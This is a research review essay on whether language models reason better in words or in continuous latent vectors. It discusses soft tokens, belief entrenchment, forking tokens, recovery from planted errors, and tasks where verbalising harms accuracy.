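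They cut written solutions into short pieces, typically of two or four tokens. One copy of the model learns to summarise the reasoning up to the end of each piece as a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and they turn this distribution into a soft token. A second copy has to write the rest of the solution from the question and the soft tokens, so the soft tokens must carry whatever the later steps need. Finally, the model learns to produce the soft tokens itself.

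On four sets of arithmetic problems, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters averaged 55.8% with these soft tokens and 53.8% with words, and took about 10 steps instead of 57. With 3 billion parameters, soft tokens led by half a percentage point. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.8% on MATH-500 with soft tokens and 73.8% with words. But the researchers capped chains at about 4,000 tokens, and the written chains on AIME averaged 4,016. Nearly all of them must have hit the cap, so the comparisons on harder problems favour the shorter method.

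To test for superposition, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 write alternative correct solutions to arithmetic problems. They scored each solution by how much probability the soft tokens gave to its words, converted the scores into shares, and computed an effective number of paths from the entropy of the shares. This number is 1 when one path has the entire share and 4 when four paths have equal shares. They took anything above 1.7 as evidence of parallel reasoning, and the average was between 3 and 4.

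This threshold is easy to pass, even for a model that consistently favours one path. Suppose the soft tokens give one path twice as much probability as another at each of ten steps. Multiplying these ratios gives 1,024 to 1 in favour of the first path. But the score averages the logarithms over the steps, which reduces the ratio to 2 to 1. The effective number of paths is then 1.89, so the model would count as following two.

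The alternative solutions also reach the same answer and share many of the same numbers. If a problem subtracts 3 and 4 from 16, one solution may subtract them in turn and another may subtract their sum, but both reach 9. A soft token that favours "9" is consistent with both. Deng and colleagues have good evidence that a trained soft token can hold several words of a solution, but much weaker evidence that it holds conflicting solutions at once.

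According to Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, Natasha Butt and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train continuous chains that did about as well as written ones on mathematics tests. We can't tell from similar accuracy whether the thoughts held several paths, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues would still like to probe this method. Wu and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning could produce parallel reasoning by itself, since it builds on what the original model can already do.

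### Packing words together is a different thing

In some newer methods, "superposition" refers to a vector that combines consecutive words of one chain. In *SuperThoughts*, Xiong, Garg and colleagues (2026) fuse each pair of neighbouring tokens into a single input and make the model write two tokens per step. *MUX* trains each thought to be a weighted sum of a longer span of written reasoning, with weights that allow the words to be recovered in full.

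In *SuperThoughts*, fusing every pair of tokens halved the number of steps but lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 15 to 21 points. Xiong and colleagues then let the model reject the second token and compute it separately whenever that token's probability fell below a threshold. With the threshold at 99.9%, the model took 36% fewer steps than in ordinary reasoning and scored 73.0% on MATH-500, compared with 72.4%. This implies the model could predict about a third of its tokens one step early with almost complete certainty.

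The model still samples its words and follows one path, so the method provides no evidence about whether reasoning in words drops alternatives. The result is consistent with the low entropy of QwQ's soft tokens. Much of a written chain involves no real choice, and any harm from committing to a path too early must come from a small share of the words.

### Learning from several solutions

If a continuous thought could hold several paths, training on several correct solutions to each question should help. *Limits of Continuous Chain-of-Thought in Multi-Step and Multi-Chain Reasoning* (Suleymanzade, Bergmeister and Jegelka, 2026) tests this with two tasks. The first is a set of 100,000 arithmetic questions with two to five different solutions each. In the second, the model computes the product of several matrices, which it can group in different ways without changing the result.

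Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* that neither Coconut nor a related method called CODI benefited from the extra solutions. In their own, more favourable test, they gave CODI several correct solutions per question and measured how often it found the right answer at least once in 512 attempts. This rate barely changed on arithmetic, from 52.3% to 52.0%, but rose from 28.4% to 37.0% on harder mathematics. Accuracy on a single attempt fell slightly in both.

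In another of their experiments, they took two correct written solutions to the same question, matched for length, and fed GPT-2 the midpoint between their embeddings at every position. The model answered correctly 99.99% of the time. When the second solution belonged to a different question, accuracy fell to 44.33%. The unrelated solution often interfered with the answer, which is a poor sign for holding rival hypotheses in one vector.

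Kim and colleagues propose compressing each correct solution into six vectors, then training a network to turn random noise into similar sequences. Each run starts from new noise and produces a new set of thoughts, which the original model uses to write an answer. The variety comes from separate runs, as it does when a model samples many written chains, rather than from a single vector.

### How many answers each method can reach

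Kim and colleagues also compare how many correct answers the same base model can reach with written reasoning and with continuous reasoning. The table shows GPT-2's results on GSM8k.

| Method | What can vary between attempts | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chains | Chain and answer | 47.5% | 89.5% |
| Soft tokens | Answer only | 48.4% | 48.5% |
| Soft tokens with Gumbel noise | Chain and answer | 48.4% | 81.6% |
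| Coconut | Answer only | 32.5% | 59.7% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | Thoughts and answer | 40.5% | 78.6% |

With plain soft tokens, 511 further attempts brought almost no improvement. The model produced the same chain each time, and by the end of that chain the answer was practically fixed. This is what we would expect from the greedy loop, and it means that running such a model repeatedly won't show what else it might have answered.

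Coconut's thoughts are also the same on every attempt, yet sampling only the answer raised the figure from 32.5% to 59.7%. Kim and colleagues' method behaved similarly. When they reused one set of thoughts for all 512 attempts, average coverage of arithmetic answers was 54.0%, compared with 54.7% for new thoughts each time. Continuous thoughts in these models don't settle the answer the way a written chain does, which gives some support to Hao's remark that a model can remain uncertain while it thinks.

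However, an uncertain answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model is holding several hypotheses. On a single attempt, Coconut's accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than that of written reasoning, so some of its uncertainty probably came from unfinished arithmetic.

Written chains reached more right answers than Kim and colleagues' method on five of six tests with GPT-2, and on all six with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They also beat soft tokens with noise in eleven of twelve comparisons and tied in the other. On MATH-500, however, Wu and colleagues found that noisy soft tokens beat written chains in Qwen2.5 models of every size they tried, with up to 32 attempts. The two studies used different models and numbers of attempts, and nobody has yet worked out which difference matters. Noise alone isn't enough to improve coverage, since CODI's coverage on GSM8k fell from 76.3% to 65.0%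 when Kim and colleagues randomly switched off parts of its network on each attempt.

Coverage also counts lucky guesses as successes. With written chains, GPT-2 solved 2.8% of MATH-500 problems on one attempt and 43.5% at least once in 512 attempts. A model that weak must have reached many of those correct answers by guessing.

### Calibration remains untested

None of these studies compares the calibration of continuous and written reasoning in the same base model, so they offer no direct experimental support for the claim that continuous thoughts would make a model's confidence more accurate. Such a comparison may exist elsewhere. The subtitle of *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean adjusting the thoughts towards regions that a second network scores as more consistent.

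Kim and colleagues come closest, by comparing the full distribution of answers from each continuous method with the distribution from written chains. Their own method matched best on average. But a close match shows only that two methods lead to the same beliefs, which could be wrong.

Coconut's thoughts never vary for a given question, so its answer probability after thinking is already its average. A fair test would compare this probability with the average over many written chains, or with agreement among them, rather than with the near certainty at the end of one chain. The choice of measure matters a great deal for written reasoning. Of the three measures Welch and colleagues tested, answer-token probability had the lowest calibration error in 13 of 16 combinations of model and task without reasoning, and agreement had the lowest in 13 of 16 with reasoning.

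There is some reason to expect Coconut to be well calibrated. When a model is trained on written solutions, the right answer always follows a correct chain, so the model learns to assign high probability to whatever the chain concludes. Coconut has to predict the answer after its own continuous thoughts, and training penalises confident wrong answers heavily. But Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained their Coconut model for 50 rounds on the same 17,886 questions, and a model can become overconfident by memorising its training answers. Kim and colleagues already have 512 scored answers per question from each method, so they could compute the calibration of agreement without training a new model.

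## Whether a chain of thought locks in its early steps

Hao and colleagues found evidence of premature commitment in a small model trained on short proofs, but current models write much longer chains. A model that reaches an answer must commit to it at some point, so the question is how early it does so and whether it can still change its answer afterwards.

### Why a change of mind should be unpredictable

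A rational reasoner can expect to change its mind, but it can't expect to change it in a particular direction. Suppose a detective gives Anna a 60% chance of being the thief and is waiting for a fingerprint test. The test matches 90% of guilty suspects and 20% of innocent ones, so the chance of a match is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. By Bayes' rule, a match would raise the probability of Anna's guilt to 87%, and a mismatch would lower it to 16%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

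0.62 × 0.871 + 0.38 × 0.158 = 0.60

This is the detective's present belief. If the average had come out at 70%, the detective would already have had reason to believe 70%. Mathematicians call a sequence of beliefs with this property a martingale. In symbols, where b is the present belief and Δb is the change still to come,

E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a test. They record a model's belief at an earlier and a later point in its reasoning, do this for many questions, and fit a straight line:

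Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error

The slope β₁, called the Martingale Score, equals the covariance of Δb and b divided by the variance of b. If the average change is zero at every starting belief, the covariance is zero and so is the slope. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

Two imaginary models illustrate the calculation:

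| Starting belief | Change in the first model | Change in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 points | +10 points |
| 40% | −5 points | −10 points |
| 60% | +5 points | −10 points |
| 80% | +10 points | +10 points |

The starting beliefs differ from their average of 50% by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. For the first model, multiplying each difference by the corresponding change in belief and adding the results gives 0.07. The squared differences add up to 0.2, so the score is 0.07/0.2, or 0.35. The second model changes its beliefs more overall but scores zero, because its changes have no linear relationship to its starting beliefs. A score of zero doesn't prove that a model is rational, because a model that raised every belief by 10 points would also score zero, even though its changes would be perfectly predictable.

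### Entrenchment in six models

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two Llama 4 models. The models forecast real events and answered questions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions. They also decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models reasoned either with no special instruction or with an instruction to question their opinion or to argue only for it. A judge model, GPT-4o, read each chain and gave a probability after every step.

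Chains of thought had positive scores in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instruction, and 48 of those scores differed significantly from zero. The average was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. He and colleagues report an average of 0.086 for conference papers, but their individual scores average to that only if one ignores the minus signs. With the signs included, the average is 0.057.

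These scores are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over several steps. Suppose a model starts at 60% on one question and 40% on another. If the slope stayed the same for ten steps, the 20-point gap would grow to 29 points with a score of 0.037 and to 53 points with a score of 0.103.

Telling the models to question their opinions lowered the average score for chains of thought only from 0.072 to 0.067. All three negative scores came from cases where models judging papers were told to argue only for their existing opinion. That instruction should have produced the strongest entrenchment, so the score doesn't always measure what it is meant to.

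In forecasting, predictions were less accurate when the Martingale Score was further from zero. A Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the result of always saying 50%. At a Martingale Score of 0.04, the forecasts were less accurate than always saying 50%. For conference papers, He and colleagues found no such relationship, perhaps because acceptance decisions are a noisy measure of quality.

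### What else could produce a positive score

A positive score doesn't show that early words caused the later opinion. Suppose a model is 90% sure of "yes" on one question and 10% sure on another, and its opinions stay fixed throughout. It words the early steps cautiously, so a reader estimates its beliefs at 60% and 40%. It states its full opinions only at the end. The recorded changes are +30 and −30 points, which gives a score of 3. A model with extreme opinions would also tend to forecast badly, so extreme opinions could explain the link with accuracy too.

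The test also assumes that early beliefs are well calibrated. If answers initially given a 70% probability are right 90% of the time, good reasoning should raise that probability, and the score will be positive. This is unlikely to explain a positive score in forecasting, because such corrections would improve the forecasts.

The judge is another possible source of the effect. It was told to give its own assessment as an outside observer, not to estimate the reasoning model's belief, and it saw all the steps at once. A judge that has seen the conclusion may shift its early estimates towards it, which would make those estimates predict the later ones. Two human raters' estimates correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72, on 20 and 18 problems, but a bias shared by the humans and GPT-4o could also produce agreement. Independent random errors would instead lower the score, because an estimate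 that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one.

The sampling temperature is a less likely explanation. He and colleagues ran most models at 0.1, which turns a 60–40 choice between two tokens into about 98–2. A model with a slight leaning would therefore argue for that side almost every time. But they ran Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and its chains of thought averaged 0.081, compared with 0.065 across all six models.

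Even if the entrenchment is real, reasoning in words may not be the cause, because He and colleagues didn't test a model that reasons without them. They also had two copies of a model debate a question in writing from opposite sides. These debates showed no clear entrenchment on forecasts, where scores averaged about −0.01 and none differed significantly from zero. On conference papers, though, the debate scores averaged 0.143, well above those for chains of thought.

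*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) provides the closest comparison with wordless reasoning. It tracks the leading answer in a model that reasons in vectors. On 32% of questions, one answer led for at least three steps before another replaced it and became the final answer. In 72% of these reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. A model can evidently settle on a superficially attractive answer without writing anything, but these figures don't show whether it does so more or less often than a model that reasons in words.

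### Words at which the answer forks

Resampling tests the effect of particular words more directly. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, had GPT-3.5 write an answer, always choosing the most probable token. At each position they then tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and sampled 30 continuations from each. This showed how the probability of each final answer changed as the text grew. They call a token a forking token if replacing it with another likely one leads to a very different outcome.

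On one question, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer for the first 33 tokens. The model then wrote "Mia", and nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. In the next step, the model claimed that she had appeared in a film she wasn't in. Its confidence in an answer rose from about 40% at the start of the text to close to 100% by the end.

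Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to look for abrupt changes in 30 examples from each of seven tasks. They found at least one in 27% of primary-school arithmetic problems, 43% of exam questions from the MMLU test, and 63% of puzzles about joining the last letters of names. They found none in simple coin-flip puzzles. Some of the changes came at words with no obvious importance. In one arithmetic problem, the likely answer depended on whether GPT-3.5 wrote an opening bracket or "by".

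Forks can also come late in a chain of thought. In one physics question, the outcome stayed uncertain until GPT-3.5 wrote the first digit of its answer, which was wrong. That digit had a probability of 54%, compared with 29% for the correct digit. The model's last equation had given the correct value, so the mistake came from the choice of that digit and not from an early commitment.

The method may exaggerate how abrupt the changes are. Bigelow and colleagues weight each sampled continuation by its probability, the same double counting that worsened Wang and colleagues' weighted votes. A few continuations can then dominate the estimate, so it may jump more than it would with 30 equally weighted samples.

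A model's belief in an answer such as "Mia Sara" can be measured as its chance of ending with that answer. When the model samples from its own probabilities, the chance before a token is exactly the average of the chances after each possible token, weighted by how likely the tokens are, so belief in this sense is a martingale for every model, however badly it reasons. A positive Martingale Score therefore means that the confidence a reader sees early in a chain differs systematically from where the chain is likely to end.

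### Continuing from a mistake

A fork does lasting harm only if the model can't recover after taking the wrong branch. Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) call this failure "tunnel vision" in *ParaThinker*. They took chains in which a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model had failed a problem from the AIME 2024 math competition. They kept openings of different lengths, up to 1,600 tokens, had the model continue each one 16 times, and measured how often it reached the right answer. The longer the opening, the less often the model succeeded.

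Some decline in accuracy is inevitable because the researchers selected chains that ended in a wrong answer, so keeping a whole chain would have given an accuracy of zero. The decline is informative because it appears early, by 1,600 tokens, when the model could use 16,000 or more. Openings of the same length from successful chains would make a useful comparison.

Wen and colleagues also found that letting a single chain run longer barely helped. The model solved 26.1% of the problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 27.4% with 128,000, but a vote among eight shorter chains solved 41.0%. They then trained the model to write eight separate chains and read all of them before answering, which raised accuracy to 48.1%. The improvement supports the idea that a single chain is restrictive, but because all eight chains were in words, it also shows that a model can avoid the restriction while still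 reasoning in language.

The point after which a failed chain becomes hard to rescue varies. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) gives examples of failed chains from Qwen3-4B that were easy to rescue when cut early, but success fell sharply at a later point and stayed low. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) cut failed chains just before the first error. New continuations from there rescued only some of the chains, so the first part of a chain doesn't always decide its outcome.

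Liao, Chen and colleagues argue in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) that the first step matters most. They define the first step as everything a model writes before the word "Alternatively", which often marks a new approach. The final accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was on average 40 points lower when it would have answered wrongly after its first step than when it would have answered correctly. Question difficulty probably explains only part of this gap. Harder questions make both the first step and the final answer more likely to be wrong, but the gap was still 33 points among the easiest questions and 43 among the hardest.

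In a second experiment, the model received a correct solution as its first step, without the sentences that stated the answer outright. In another version, the answer was changed by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. Accuracy was 94.8% with the correct solution and 28.5% with the altered one. This comparison overstates the harm from a wrong start, because the correct solution helped the model reach 94.8%. The fair baseline is the model's accuracy given the question alone.

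### Answers settled before the text states them

If a model chooses its answer before it writes the reasoning, the reasoning states that choice but didn't cause it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states, to predict the model's final answer from part of a chain. They also cut chains short and made the model answer at once. For comparison, they had another language model read the text so far and report which answer, if any, that text indicated.

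On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the text revealed a conclusion. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. One of these chains went through all four options three times without any change in the probe's confidence.

The result was different on graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. In DeepSeek-R1, the accuracy of the probe and the text reader started low and rose together, so the model seems to have worked out its answers as it wrote. The contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker in GPT-OSS.

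*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that a probe is a limited measure of belief, because it can find information in a network that doesn't amount to the model's current preference. The forced answers are better evidence, since they show what the model would say. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, went further by changing the hidden states. They studied decisions about whether to call an external tool, which a probe could sometimes predict before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the hidden states towards the opposite decision reversed the model's choice in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the chain of thought often went on to justify the new decision.

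Some revisions in the text correspond to changes inside the network. On a question about Python, DeepSeek-R1's probe favoured the answer for Python 2 until the text stated that the question was about Python 3, and then the text and the probe's prediction changed together. Backtracking and similar revisions were about twice as frequent per step in chains where the probe was not fully confident. But Boppana and colleagues couldn't establish which comes first. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's prediction, whereas GPT-OSS's revisions tended to precede them, and the pattern depended on how the researchers defined a shift.

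Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains of thought after every sentence to find where confidence in an answer rose most. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence often took the model from little confidence to its final answer. This jump came after 13 to 23% of the chain in a Gemma model and 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task. The researchers left out questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning, so these figures exclude the cases where the models are likely to commit earliest.

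Before that point, gpt-oss-20b often gave another answer a fairly high probability (0.69 on average) and then dropped it. So fairly high confidence partway through doesn't necessarily lock a model in. Separate chains for the same problem also tended to go through the same provisional answers. This suggests that the wrong answers a model considers depend mostly on the problem and the model's training, and less on chance in the choice of words.

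After the jump, the models kept checking and hedging, but this had little effect on the answer. When Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in the later text, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer 95% of the time. Altering half of the numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the later text still had some influence.

When a model commits to an answer also depends on how commitment is defined. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed only once it would answer correctly at every later point where its chain of thought might be cut off. By this stricter standard, models doing written arithmetic committed near the end of the chain. They could sometimes answer correctly from the question alone, then answer incorrectly if cut off partway through the chain, and answer correctly again later.

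### How often models recover

The strongest argument against lock-in is that trained reasoning models go back and correct their mistakes. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted an error, such as changing an overtime rate from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal pay, and the original model had to continue from the altered text, which was presented as its own.

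| Model | GSM8K, normal → with error | MATH-500, normal → with error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% → 10.8% | 59.0% → 18.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% → 43.1% | 75.0% → 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% → 41.8% | 85.1% → 54.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% → 66.4% | 85.5% → 61.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% → 89.3% | 91.9% → 90.0% |

DeepSeek R1 recovered almost completely. Even Llama 3.3 70B, which had no special training for long reasoning, solved over 40% of the GSM8K problems. In the overtime example, it wrote 1.5, noted that the question gave 1.2, and corrected itself. A written error therefore doesn't always carry through to the answer. But many of the planted errors contradicted the question, so a model could find them by rereading it. A model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to spot, because they were plausible enough for it to generate.

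Liao and colleagues built a harder test from real mistakes. They paired 53 competition problems with flawed first steps written by a small reasoning model, using only steps from which two small models had failed to recover. They tested eight models of various sizes. Seven scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower, or about two to six problems, when they continued from the flawed step than when they started from the question alone. The largest, Qwen3-235B, solved only 47.2% of the problems either way.

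Early errors in a chain of thought seem more likely to reach the answer than late ones. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), planted errors carried through to the answer in 33.5% of cases when they came early and 22.5% when they came late. Models corrected early errors slightly more often than late ones (29.3% compared with 23.6%), but they bypassed late errors more often. Task difficulty had a larger effect than error position, and the samples were too small to separate the two effects fully.

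Models backtrack less often once they have written down an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models and located every point where a chain reached a possible answer. Over 90% of the reasoning between one such point and the next left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to the right one. The reasoning after the first answer took up 16.8 to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

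These percentages make correction look rarer than it is, because they include first answers that were already right and didn't need correcting. If a model's first answers were right 80% of the time, a gain of 2.5 points would remove an eighth of its errors. Kang and colleagues also count only changes made after a complete answer has appeared, so they miss cases where a model abandons an approach before finishing it.

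Training may help models recover from bad early steps. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trains models to continue from the openings of failed chains of thought.

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models often didn't recover from problems they could identify. When asked about a passage that solved a different question, the models usually recognised that it was irrelevant, but they tended to carry on with the same passage when the researchers inserted it into their reasoning. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to continue from short irrelevant passages. Adding "But wait, let me think again" greatly improved recovery from passages with a wrong solution, but the models still did much better when they started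 again from the question.

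## Whether models do worse on the tasks where verbalising harms people

If reasoning in words harms language models the way verbal overshadowing harms people, models should do worse on the same tasks when they reason first. Liu, Geng and colleagues tested this prediction in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (October 2024; ICML 2025). They took six tasks on which thinking in words makes people worse, built larger versions for models, and compared models that answered at once with models that reasoned first. Reasoning clearly hurt performance on three tasks and had mixed effects on the other three.

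A drop in accuracy could mean that language is a poor medium for the task because words leave out what matters. It could also mean that the model overthinks, either by writing too much or by following an unhelpful line of reasoning when words could express a better one. Clearer instructions or an earlier stop should reverse the drop if overthinking is the cause, even though the model still reasons in words, but they shouldn't help much if the cause is language.

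### Strings from a hidden grammar

An artificial grammar is a small network of points joined by arrows, each marked with a letter. Following the arrows from start to finish spells out a string such as DGBDC. Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars with six points each. For each grammar, a model saw 15 strings and then judged whether 44 new ones fit the grammar. The researchers had changed a letter in half of the new strings so that they didn't fit. Guessing would get half of the 4,400 problems right.

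| Model | Answers at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only model that didn't do worse when it reasoned. The paper's abstract gives a larger drop of 36.3 points on a sample of 440 problems, but this compares two different models. GPT-4o scored 94.0% by answering at once, and OpenAI's o1-preview, whose reasoning the researchers couldn't switch off, scored 57.7%. An appendix gives a fairer comparison using GPT-4o alone. On 440 problems, it scored 94.0% when it answered at once and 62.5% when it reasoned, so most of the gap remains within a single model.

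In one failure, GPT-4o rejected the string DGBDQC for having six letters. It wrote that all the examples had seven, although several had five or six. Every pair of neighbouring letters in DGBDQC occurs somewhere in the examples, so comparing pairs would have suggested the right answer, which was to accept the string. But when Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to look at pairs, its accuracy rose only to 68.4%. It was 64.5% when the model wrote five lines of reasoning and voted for the best one.

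Neither remedy scored close to answering immediately, which makes this the study's best evidence that words are a poor medium for reasoning. A model may learn which letters tend to follow which without being able to state the pattern. But the strings are text that a chain of thought can copy exactly, so GPT-4o may just have compared them badly. On grammars with only three points, it scored 100% with or without a chain of thought.

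### Matching a face

For the face test, Liu and colleagues used an image generator to make 500 problems. The model saw one face and had to find the same person among five other pictures. All six pictures in a problem fitted the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour, and hair colour, length and type. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Answers at once | Reasons first |
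|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2% | 6.0% |

All six scores fell, though the drop for the larger InternVL2 model could be due to chance. Both InternVL2 models scored worse than random guessing because weak models often replied that all the pictures showed the same person. The InternVL2 results are therefore poor evidence about face matching.

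In a sample failure, GPT-4o picked a face because its ear shape and hairstyle matched, even though the researchers had given every candidate the same kind of hair. This resembles the effect proposed in people, that describing a face makes them compare separate features instead of the whole. If the main problem were a shortage of distinguishing words, the harm should shrink when the candidates have different descriptions. In Hatano and colleagues' small network, a description that fitted only the right faces did no harm. But when Liu and colleagues tried this easier version on 100 problems, reasoning in words lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 61% to 32%, a larger drop than before, so a lack of suitable words can't be the whole explanation.

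### Vehicles that break the rule

People who try to explain why things belong to a category tend to look for a general rule, which slows them down when the rule has exceptions. In the version for models, the model sorted lists of ten vehicles into class A or class B. One feature, such as "drives on glaciers" or "used on safaris", indicated the right class for about 80% of the vehicles, and three other features were irrelevant. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so a model could classify every vehicle correctly by remembering which plate went with which class. The model went through each list up to 15 times, with feedback after every answer, and all its earlier answers stayed in its input.

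Across 240 lists, GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered at once and 12.5 when it reasoned, an increase of 331%. The increase was 178% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2.3 to 6.4) and 129% for Claude 3 Opus (2.4 to 5.5). GPT-4o's average with reasoning would have been higher without the limit of 15 passes, because it often hadn't learned the whole list by then. When it reasoned, its accuracy levelled off at about 80%, the share of vehicles that followed the general rule.

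GPT-4o seems to have committed to a rule too early, but the solution could be put into words. When Liu and colleagues told it to ignore the other features and check whether it had already seen the same plate, it got every vehicle right on the second pass in all 15 trials, with or without reasoning. In another test, they replaced the plates with a 0 or 1 that always indicated the class. The perfect rule could now be stated in one short sentence, but when GPT-4o reasoned, it failed to sort a list perfectly within seven passes in 29 of 30 trials.

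The harm here therefore comes from a poor strategy. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the vehicle experiment, uses a distinction from cognitive science between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does under particular conditions. GPT-4o had the competence to reason its way through the vehicles, but it didn't do so when given the usual request to think step by step.

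### Three tasks where the human pattern did not carry over

In one of the remaining tasks, a model must judge whether two statements can both be true: "If A, then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B". People become worse at spotting the contradiction if they first explain how such statements could both be true. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one of three sets of sentences, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 55.6% to 81.6%. It lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2% and Claude 3 Opus's from 62.7% to 58.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that models can draw on the formal logic in their training text, whereas the people in the original study had no training in logic.

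Another task shows two glasses of different shapes, one with water in it. The model chooses how full the other must be for both to start pouring at the same angle. People do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason in words. Liu and colleagues expected no such difference in models, which have no experience of movement to draw on, and found that reasoning in words didn't significantly change accuracy in any of the five they tested. But one model's accuracy fell from 39% to 31%, and with only 100 problems, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

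In the last task, the model chooses the best of four apartments from a long list of their good and bad points. People can choose worse after deliberating, plausibly because they can't keep all the details in mind. A model can reread the details, and reasoning mostly helped. When the best apartment was clearly better than the rest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 81% to 95%. Llama 3.1 70B's scores fell sharply, but only because it often gave no answer after reasoning. Liu and colleagues accept that their changes to the tasks may have removed the harm from reasoning, and that a model with limited memory might choose worse after deliberating, as people do.

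### How far the parallel goes

To check whether human failures are a useful guide, Liu and colleagues compared the 50 changes in accuracy from their six tasks with 378 from earlier research on chains of thought. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier results, and none had an average drop as large as theirs. This comparison overstates the certainty, because 50 results from six tasks aren't independent. The 50 also include the comparison between o1-preview and GPT-4o, and Llama's missing answers about apartments. Still, the researchers found some unusually large drops by looking at tasks where people fail.

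These experiments measured the models' accuracy but not their beliefs. Nobody asked the models how confident they were or sampled many chains of thought to see how often the answers agreed. A model that gets more faces wrong could also report less confidence in its choices, and its calibration would then be no worse.

The face test also differs from the human experiment in that the models had both the original face and the candidates in their input throughout, while witnesses had to rely on a memory, which may fade or change. Liu and colleagues considered adding a distracting task between the pictures, as in the human studies, but found in early trials that such tasks either garbled the output or had little effect, since the first picture was still in the model's input.

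A model doesn't always use a picture that is available to it. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) took questions about pictures that a model could answer correctly by itself and placed a false statement about the picture at the start of the model's thinking. Across ten models, the false claim ended up in the answer 46% of the time. On questions that a model had answered with a probability above 0.99, it recovered in fewer than half the cases. *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (2026) found that, for 79 of 80 pictures tested, once a model has stated a fact about the picture, its later answers about that fact depend less on the stored picture. This resembles the idea that a verbal memory competes with an intact visual one. But relying on a description does no harm when the description is right, and the false statements in the first study were written by the researchers rather than the models.

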